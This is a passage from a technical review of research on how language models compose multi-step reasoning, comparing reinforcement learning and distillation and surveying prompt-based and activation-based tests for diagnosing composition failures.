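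Ye and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers stem mainly from these false internal signals. The readiness figures support a weaker claim, because in most errors the probe correctly classified the quantity as not ready and the model computed it anyway. The probe may also detect which step is coming next. In the training solutions the next step is always ready, so a probe could learn to classify a quantity as ready whenever the model is about to compute it. It would then wrongly classify any premature step as ready, whatever the cause. The probe can't rely only on this cue, because it was about as accurate on quantities that the question doesn't need.

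A model's ability to choose steps also depends on how many layers it has. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size, even though both wrote out their solutions. Before writing each sentence, a model still has to work out which quantities depend on which.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, supplied both the facts and the plan in the prompt, so the model did not have to choose the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of five-letter words. In every turn, the user supplies a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

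If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to 50% is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

Real models did worse than their first-step accuracy would predict. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run dropped below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. In this test the models reported each total without reasoning in between. Accuracy per turn also declined as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so inherited errors do not explain the decline.

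Accuracy declined partly because the text grew longer and partly because it contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, the team rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of errors rose, as it did for smaller models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model's own mistakes may work like the corrupted examples that Jiao and colleagues put in their prompts, creating a pattern of wrong answers that competes with a working rule for addition. Self-conditioning would then be a form of interference, but nobody has examined the internal activations in this task.

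Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition, meaning that their own earlier errors did not make new ones more likely, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have been unaffected because their reasoning about each new turn did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that do not reason, which suggests that the content of those turns accounts for at least some of the self-conditioning.

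The same study measured how many words models from 2025 could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled at most six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. The task is easier than most long tasks because a model can add the numbers in any order.

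### Borrowing the timing from a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the base model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn rewards more likely. In distillation, it learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) asks whether such training teaches new kinds of step or only when to use the steps a base model can already do. Its method, *constructive model diffing*, tries to rebuild the difference between the base and reasoning models from a few understandable parts and measures how much of the improvement those parts reproduce.

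The researchers first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into types. They recorded the model's activations while it answered questions from many fields and averaged them over each sentence. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct each average from a few components out of a fixed set. The set had 5 to 15 components, and a sentence could use at most three, so each component stands for a broad type of sentence. Another language model named the types from examples, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers". When the researchers repeated the process for one model with five random seeds, 93% of the components matched between runs on average.

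Next, they trained a steering vector for each type. The base model read solutions that the reasoning model had written. Wherever the base model would have chosen a different next token, the autoencoder assigned a type c to the reasoning model's state at that point. The team then adjusted the vector v for that type so that the change

h → h + α(h, c) v

made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. Here h is the base model's residual stream about 37% of the way through its layers, and α is a strength set by a small extra network.

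The finished hybrid runs both models on the same text. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If their predictions differ, the reasoning model's state selects a type, and the base model, with that type's vector added, writes the token. The reasoning model thus determines when to steer and which vector to use, but every token is one the base model predicts, with or without steering.

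The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering 60% of the gap between the other two. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered, averaged over three mathematics tests. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, the R1-Distill models by distillation, and QwQ by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

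| Base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 95% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 81% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 62% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | −2% | 12–16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 8B | −3% | 13–18% |
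| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill 14B | 19% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill 32B | 20% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 20% | 22–29% |

The average is about 76% for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, although their individual results average about 8.5%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

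### What the construction itself brings in

Besides the base model and a schedule for applying the vectors, the hybrid uses the full reasoning model, which processes the text as it is generated and whose tokens were the training targets for the vectors. Venhoff and colleagues tested what each part contributes by breaking one part at a time in the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. The intact hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on the two tests used.

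| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Random type, trained vectors | 20 to 28% |
| Right type, random vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random type and random vectors, trained strengths | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

These controls rule out some simple explanations. The extra network that sets the strength can't solve problems without meaningful vectors, and applying an arbitrary vector at the right moment hurts performance. The type, the direction and, at least in the smaller model, the position all matter.

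Venhoff and colleagues also argue that steering so few tokens, with so few vectors, can't carry enough information to supply the answers, but the capacity is large enough. In a 500-token solution with 60 steered tokens, the choice of positions and of one of 15 vectors at each could carry up to about 500 bits, while a three-digit answer takes about 10. Hidden answers are still unlikely, because nothing in the training encourages such a code, but a much cruder hint would help. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit, the reasoning model's different prediction shows where to steer, and a vector trained to change the base model's choice may tip it towards the right digit.

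The word "when" has the same problem. Suppose reinforcement learning had taught the model a new way to notice that a result is implausible. In the hybrid, this ability would appear only as a well-timed switch to a checking step, so the method would count it as timing. A stricter version of the experiment would use a simple classifier on the base model's own activations to choose when to switch. If that recovered nearly as much performance, the base model would already have most of what it needs to choose its steps.

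Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The reasoning models received an instruction to work step by step, while the base model and the hybrid received only the question. In the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, about 30% of the steered tokens were of a type called "Answer Declarations". The vectors there may partly help the base model finish with a clear answer, which a better prompt might also achieve. That pair's 95% is also a share of a small gap, about 9 points on MATH500.

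The comparison with distillation is best controlled at 32 billion parameters, where the three reasoning models share one base model and score within 3 points of each other on MATH500. Recovery was 68% for reinforcement learning and 20% for the other two. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 93% on MATH500 and the other model scored 59%, so there was more performance to explain for the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean that single vectors capture the effects of distillation poorly.

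Their results are good evidence that the base models could already do many of the steps but often failed to use them at the right point. The results don't show how much of the ability to choose steps was new. All four cases of reinforcement learning also come from one project and start from Qwen2.5. Its base models already reason well without special prompting, according to earlier work cited in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026).

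### Teaching a model to compose functions

Made-up functions avoid uncertainty about what a base model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering them, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does by having it solve examples with the definitions in view, then training it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed.

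After that, the model saw only the functions' names. Given func_15(func_16(x)), it had to apply func_16, write down the result and apply func_15 to it. The team divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final string, with *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates its own correct solutions.

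| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | About 90% | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | About 30% |

If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy on each function would get 81% of pairs right. The model that scored under 25% therefore had a large composition failure, even though it could write out every step. More training on single functions did not fix this. Reinforcement learning on pairs removed much of the failure and raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to 15%, although training had never included more than two functions at once. Afterward, the model less often ignored part of the expression or misread how the functions were nested, and 55% of its remaining failures came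 from getting a single function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic steps but practised composition only on strings solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty. This suggests that it had learned something general about using one result as input to the next step.

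### Does reinforcement learning select skills or create them?

Yuan and colleagues present their result as a reply to work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions over many attempts. The trained models led on a single attempt, but the lead shrank as both got more tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called *pass@k*, is

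pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400 attempts. A trained model that solves it in half of its attempts leads by 49 points on a single attempt, but by less than 2 points when both models get 400. One interpretation is that the base model could already produce the solution, and training made it more common.

Yuan and colleagues answer that such comparisons mostly use problems that base models can already solve sometimes, which leaves little reason to learn anything new. On the harder compositions they tested, the base model almost never succeeded even with many attempts, and reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the same pattern in problems about simplifying logic circuits. After training,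 Qwen3-4B could find within 16 attempts the kind of short, valid solution that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. They also trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning first made the single rules more reliable and then merged several of them into larger valid steps, which the model reused.

The best controlled evidence for selection comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backwards from the end, which suits the second. They taught the model one or both strategies on problems of 2 to 5 steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems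 of 6 to 9 steps.

| Strategies taught | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Both, assigned at random | 47% | 96% |

A model that had learned both strategies soon used the one that suited each problem, while a model that had learned only one never developed the other. The model that could only work backwards still improved from 39% to 96% on problems suited to that strategy, so training made the strategy itself more reliable as well as improving the choice between strategies.

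The two sides' results on composition conflict directly. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues linked three to five problems so that each used an earlier answer, reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two linked parts. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, although it had learned the separate skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report a similar result for four Qwen3 and Llama models writing short programs. Supervised examples taught the models to compose, and reinforcement learning preserved that ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions.

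Differences in the starting success rate could explain much of this conflict. The usual training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences in reward, so it has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. With groups of eight attempts, 57% of groups will include at least one success if the model succeeds 10% of the time, but fewer than 1% will if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on chains of three to five, which may have been too hard for a model that had never seen two parts linked.

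*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy even with a large training budget. With all the functions, a warm-up on worked compositions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of functions, accuracy reached about 48% after the warm-up and about 61% after reinforcement learning.

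Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, put the dependence on earlier success into a formula. They separate skills, such as substituting a value, from the choice of which earlier result to use next. Suppose a model makes a particular choice with probability q, and that this choice raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ. Among the model's successful attempts, the share that contain the choice exceeds q by

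q(1 − q)Δ / P(success)

If a model makes a useful choice in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 50% of attempts with that choice and 10% of those without it, the choice appears in 4.8% of successful attempts. Training on the successful attempts therefore makes the choice more common, and further rounds can repeat the effect. If the model never makes the choice, the successful attempts contain no examples of it, so training on them does not have this effect.

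The formula also shows why the two sides can describe one process differently. If a problem needs four good choices in a row and the base model makes each one 10% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.01% of attempts and has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate for each choice to 90%, the model solves the problem in 66% of attempts. This is selection, because the base model could already make each choice. It is also a new skill as Yuan and colleagues define it, a systematic combination that solves previously unsolvable problems, because the base model almost never produced the complete solution. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, the high recovery in the hybrids is consistent with selection of single steps but gives little evidence of how rare the complete solutions were before training.

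Models learn some ways of combining steps sooner than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of a model's Countdown solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and with structures it had not seen. It mastered solutions that divide the work evenly, such as (8 × 3) + (6 − 2), before deeply nested ones. It stayed weakest when most of the work was on the right, as in 9 − (8 − (6 − 2)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write the 9 and the minus sign before it has worked out what follows.

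In experiments from both sides, practising the parts separately was not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills was less useful for composition. When Kong and colleagues left a function out of reinforcement learning, practising it alone did not repair the damage, but practising it in combinations did. Similarly, the 8-layer model could not use a fact as a second step if it had seen that fact only by itself.

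The benefit extends to ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and trained models of four sizes on them. On chains of three problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%.

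## Tests that change the prompt or the training

Training on composed problems can raise accuracy without showing what was wrong beforehand. If a model wrongly gives 2006 as the birth year of a book's author, the cause could be a missing computation or any kind of composition failure. A researcher can narrow down the cause by changing the prompt or training the model briefly, then checking whether the answer changes. These tests don't require access to the model's activations, so they also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

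The table shows what four diagnoses predict for the book question. It assumes that the model answers without written reasoning and that any missing or inactive step is the one from the author to the year.

| Test | Missing computation | Gating failure | Chaining failure | Readout failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the author's name | Still wrong | Right only if the name also activates the birth-year step | Right | Usually still wrong, because the model already had the year |
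| Ask for the author, then for that author's birth year | Second answer wrong | Both right | Both right | Second answer right only if the short question avoids the fault |
| Change the wording or format | Wrong in every format | Right in some formats | Little change | Right if the new format avoids whatever blocks the year |
| Sample many answers | Right as often as a guess | Sometimes right if the step is partly active | Rarely better than a guess | Often better than a guess, but the right year may never appear |
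| Train briefly on a few examples | Little gain on other authors | Quick gain, including on other authors | Quick gain only if the later layers can already use the fact | Quick gain, including on other authors |

No single test separates all four kinds of failure. A new format can fix both a gating failure and a readout failure, as new separators did for one of the models that miscounted apples. Interference is also hard to distinguish from these two, because a new format may remove the cue that triggers the wrong rule. If the missing step is the one from the title to the author, stating the author's name will fix the answer, so the researcher also has to ask the model who wrote the book.

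### Stating the bridge entity

In an invented example, a model gets 1,000 two-step questions. When asked the parts separately, it solves both parts of 640 questions. It solves 380 of the whole questions, all among those 640, so it fails on the other 260. The failure rate F / B is 260/640, or 41%.

Some of these failures may be noise. Suppose the model gets each part wrong 5% of the time when asked again. It would then get both parts right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Even if it combined steps perfectly, it would still fail about 62 of the 640 questions, so noise would explain about 62 of the 260 failures.

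The researcher now adds a sentence naming the author to each of the 260 failed questions, without changing the other wording. The model gets 230 of them right. On those questions the second step exists and can run, so the fault lies in producing the bridge entity within the forward pass or in passing it to the second step. Of the 30 questions that are still wrong, about 13 are expected, since the second step fails 5% of the time anyway. The other 17 or so could be gating or readout failures.

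The figure of 230 slightly overstates the effect of stating the name. Most of the 62 noise failures would have come right on a second attempt without it, so the name itself probably corrected about 170 answers. Asking the same 260 questions again with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would measure this directly. A second control is to name the wrong author. If the model then gives that person's birth year, it is using the name and not just benefiting from a longer prompt.

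*Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, using facts that the researchers had written into a memory module added to a language model. The model answered 13 of 50 two-step questions correctly, and 27 when the prompt stated the bridge entity. The gate to the module was almost fully open throughout, which rules out a closed gate as the cause of the failures. The model still got 23 questions wrong with the bridge entity stated, so a missing bridge entity cannot explain all the failures either.

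### Correct and corrupted prerequisites

Many tasks have several intermediate results, and a researcher can give the model all of them, only one, or false ones. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. They split ten tasks into 46 smaller questions and recorded which questions depend on which. To add up the dice in a picture, for example, a model has to find the dice, identify the top face of each and count its dots.

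Three measures describe how well a model answers a question X whose *prerequisites* are the earlier questions it depends on:

- Natural capability: NC = P(X is right, with no prerequisites supplied)
- Intrinsic capability: IC = P(X is right, with correct answers to all prerequisites in the prompt)
- Resilience capability: RC = P(X is right, with incorrect answers to all prerequisites in the prompt)

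IC − NC estimates how many errors come from earlier steps. The remainder, 1 − IC, is the error rate when the model has every earlier result, which suggests a fault in the step itself. If RC is below NC, false results mislead the model. The table gives averages over the 12 models for questions that have prerequisites.

| Kind of question | NC | IC | Errors that remain (1 − IC) | Share of errors removed |
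|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 39% | 29% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 28% | 53% |

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive questions, which involve counting, arithmetic or causes. When given correct prerequisites, they scored second highest on these questions. Hu and colleagues report that this removed 54% of the errors, a figure calculated from rounded scores. On spatial and temporal questions, almost three quarters of the errors remained, so the models seem to have more trouble with the spatial and temporal steps themselves.

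A large IC − NC doesn't by itself show a composition failure. If a model can't identify the top face of a die even when asked only that, supplying the answer makes up for a missing computation. The researcher therefore also needs to measure the model's accuracy on each prerequisite separately. In this study, the prerequisite that helped most when supplied was rarely the one the models did worst on. Supplying only the most helpful one gave 84% of the gain from supplying them all. This may mean that models often fail to use results they can produce, or just that some prerequisites matter more to the final answer.

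Incorrect prerequisites lowered accuracy on perception and spatial questions in all 12 models, but raised it on cognitive questions in 10 of them. One likely reason is that even a false answer shows the model which steps the task involves. The false answers were also often close to the truth (for example, within 2 of a true count of 5). From about the 14th step of one long task onwards, a false position helped the models choose the next action about as much as the true one.

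Some of the gain on cognitive questions may therefore come from seeing the steps laid out. If that is enough, the model already had the steps but did not use them, which is closer to a gating failure than to a broken chain. IC − RC better measures what the correct values contribute, because both prompts list the same steps. The comparison is still uneven, because the team drew boxes and paths on some images to accompany correct answers but never incorrect ones.

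### Asking for the steps one at a time

A researcher can also ask the model to produce the intermediate results in order, instead of supplying them. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tests this on questions that require two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The actress's name, Shirley Temple, is in the first document, and her position, chief of protocol, is in the second. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, and the languages were English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

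The model had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the whole question wrong. This share is F / (1 − W), so it isn't comparable with F / B. The 18% comes from questions and documents that were all in Chinese. When the documents involved other languages, the share averaged between 5% and 11%, depending on the language of the question. Mixing languages therefore didn't increase the share of errors that were composition failures, except slightly for questions in Russian.

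The team then prompted the model in three stages:

1. The model answers the first sub-question.
2. The researchers insert that answer into the second sub-question, and the model answers it.
3. The model sees both sub-questions with its answers and answers the original question.

On the composition failures, this raised the average score from 7.16 to 39.77 out of 100, where the score measures word overlap with the reference answer. Asking the model to think step by step helped less. Replacing the model's sub-answers with correct ones made little further difference, as expected, because the model had already solved both parts of these questions. Correct sub-answers helped more on the full set of questions, where some of the model's own were wrong.

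A score of 39.77 is surprisingly low, because by the third stage the prompt contains the answer to the second sub-question. That is normally also the answer to the whole question, so a model that copied it should score close to 100. A failure to pass on the bridge entity can't explain the remaining errors. Scoring may explain some of them, since a correct answer in the wrong language or with extra words loses points. Any others resemble readout failures, because the prompt contains the right answer and the model writes something else. Meng and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, because someone has to write the sub-questions first.

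Asking about each step separately can also make a working step look missing. For up to 33% of the whole questions it answered correctly, the model failed to name the bridge entity when asked for it directly. It still seems to have used the first document, which accounted for at least a third of the two documents' measured influence on the answer. Adding documents on similar topics also lowered its score more than adding unrelated ones.

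### Changing the format

If a model fails a question in one format but passes it in another, it probably has the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to test 13 models on 2,150 single facts from Wikipedia. They called a fact *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article, in either of two versions of the test. They called a fact *known* if the model passed all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, the model had to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and also say where Oasis played its first gig. A model passed a question if it answered correctly in more than half of the graded attempts, of which there were usually eight.

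The frontier models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. This is what one would expect from a gating failure in a single step, since the model has encoded the fact but recalls it only for some questions.

One standard is stricter than the other, though, which inflates the gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, whatever its format, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but four out of four only 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though format makes no difference.

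Other comparisons in the study avoid this problem. Models did worse on questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia mentions the two items, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. The models therefore seem to store the link between the two items in some form, although recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

### Sampling many answers

Repeated sampling can overstate or understate what a model knows. If a model knows nothing about an author and guesses among 50 plausible birth years, 1,000 samples will almost certainly include the right one, so a single correct sample is weak evidence that the model knows the year. A better test is whether 1971, Boyne's birth year, comes up more often for his book than for similar books by other people.

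Failing to sample a correct answer is also weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, and on 56% of the questions every sample was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the list and ranked all the candidates with a linear probe trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones.

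On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This shows that a model can contain information that favours the right answer and still fail to give it. It does not prove that the model had stored each fact, because the probe may partly detect what makes an answer plausible.

### Recovery after brief training

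If a skill is present but inactive, a little training should bring it back. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose training they controlled. They trained one model to count the letter a in a string, then to count b in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore count b correctly by counting a and adding one. Afterwards it seemed to have lost the ability to count a, but removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored it. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a *wrapper* around the old skill.

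*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found something similar in ordinary language models. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters gave up to half the improvement from training all of them, and training thousands or tens of thousands gave 95%. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 200 bytes, which is far too little for a large body of new facts but could be enough for a short rule.

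A related approach measures how much a model has to absorb from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, so it is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 10 bits if it was about 1/1,000.

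Suppose a model's loss is 10 bits on the first example and 1 bit on the next 19, and L is 1. Its EDL is 29 − 20 = 9 bits. If another model's loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 1 over 100 examples, its average is 5.5 bits and its EDL is 550 − 100 = 450 bits. The first pattern suggests that training brought out an existing skill, and the second that it taught a new one. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and found that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example was sometimes enough to bring out an existing skill.

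Quick recovery still doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that a hidden skill and an absent one can look identical before training, and that models learn an answer format quickly. If a model has been answering the book question in a full sentence, or misreading it and giving the publication year, a few examples may correct that and raise its score sharply. A model can also learn a new rule from a few examples if the rule is simple enough. Good demonstrations can also teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues.

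The necessary control is to train the model equally on a matched task that it is known to be unable to do. Jain and colleagues ran a version of this with models that write short children's stories. Some models had learned to write plot twists and were then trained further in a way meant to remove them. The control model had never seen stories with twists. Two of the six retrained versions started from the same rate of twists as the control, so they give the fairest comparison.

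| Steps of training on twists | First suppressed model | Second suppressed model | Model that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up, so the final results alone would show no difference. The control had already improved a good deal after 30 steps, so a quick gain means little without a control for comparison. The early differences may also be less certain than they look, because nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one sixteenth and each may come from only 16 stories. The loss curves are stronger evidence, because the suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

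For the book question, the control task should have the same form and use facts that the model knows individually but can't combine. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses invented people, and the facts about those who appeared only in biographies nearly meet this requirement.

A researcher could train one copy of a model on 20 two-step questions about real authors and another copy on 20 about invented people, with the same answer format and number of steps, and then test each copy on names outside its training set. If only the copy trained on real authors improved, learning the format could not explain the gain, and the model probably already had most of what it needed to combine those facts. If both improved equally, the training could have taught the model to combine facts, so the gain would be weak evidence of what it could do before.

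## Tests that read or change internal activations

Researchers who have a model's weights can search its activations for the author or the birth year, or change an activation and see whether the right year comes out. Either method can give a positive result in a model with no composition failure, so interpreting that result depends heavily on the controls.

### Probes and the logit lens

Suppose a model answers 2006 for Boyne's book, but a linear probe decodes 1971 from a late layer. The probe may have memorised its training examples or may be detecting something correlated with the year. Even if the layer does encode the year, the model may never use it.

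A *control task* measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each name a random label and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. If the original probe scores 90% and the control probe scores 70%, only the 20-point difference is evidence about the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, credit Hewitt and Liang (2019) with this method.

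The random-label control can't show whether a probe is reading a proxy, because random labels have no natural correlates. The counting probes could have been reading one, since word length or list position might predict the count. For the book question, a researcher could test the probe on writers from the same period and genre who were born in different years.

The best test of whether the model uses the signal is to take questions it answers correctly, remove the direction that the probe reads, and check whether the answers become wrong. If they do, and removing random directions does little harm, the model normally relies on that signal. Finding the signal on a failed question then suggests a readout failure. If the answers stay correct, the probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use.

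The logit lens has no training step, so it can't memorise labels. If it ranks 1971 first in layer 20 and 2006 first at the end, the right year was already in a form the output matrix could decode, and later layers changed the ranking. This is better evidence of readout failure or interference than a probe gives. The lens can still show an association that the model doesn't use, because a famous title may bring up its author whatever the question is. Asking for the book's publisher is a useful control. If "Boyne" appears just as strongly there, its appearance in the birth-year question is not evidence that the model identified the author as a first step towards the year.

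### Information that is available from the start

Karim and colleagues put the idea of "present but not used" into a formula. Let V be the correct value, H the model's internal state at the position where it answers, and Y the highest-scoring of the possible values. Karim and colleagues define

I_avail = I(V; H)

I_used = I(V; Y)

η = I_used / I_avail

I(V; H) is the *mutual information* between V and H, which is how much knowing H reduces the uncertainty about V. In their task, V is one of about 50 equally likely words, so the uncertainty is about log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. The model computes Y from H, so Y can't contain more information about V than H does. The routing efficiency η therefore lies between 0 and 1.

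They estimate the used information from the error rate ε among M possible values, with a result known as Fano's inequality:

I_used ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is wrong. Qwen2.5 3B ranked the right value above the others in 25.5% of trials, which gives at least 0.64 bits. The same formula gives 3.35 bits for the probe's 74%. The ratio of the two results, about 19%, is not a valid estimate of efficiency. The probe's figure covers only trials with wrong values, so Karim and colleagues treat it as a rough proxy, and the ratio of two lower bounds is not a bound on the efficiency.

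Mutual information doesn't measure correctness either. If a model always output the word after V in an alphabetical list of the 50 values, every answer would be wrong, but each would identify V exactly. The used information would be the full 5.6 bits, and the efficiency would be 100%.

A more basic objection is that the prompt already determines the answer, so the starting vectors of all the tokens together contain the full 5.6 bits before the first layer runs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely loses no information about its input in any layer, and they cite evidence that this is nearly true of trained models. If H is a whole layer, the available information is therefore 5.6 bits in every layer, even in an untrained network, and the efficiency is just the used information divided by a constant.

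Karim and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this objection by defining H only at the answer position. The starting vector there contains nothing about V, and a probe on it scored 1.9%, about chance. But attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so with unlimited precision even this one vector could soon differ for every prompt. They also argue that information fades with distance, but their proof assumes that each step between the value and the question loses some of it.

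Factual questions show the problem most clearly. A book's title determines its author's birth year, so a large enough probe that had memorized books and their authors' birth years could get 1971 from the title's tokens, even in a model that has never encountered Boyne's birth year. The formula would then count the year as available information that the model fails to use, even though the model never computed it.

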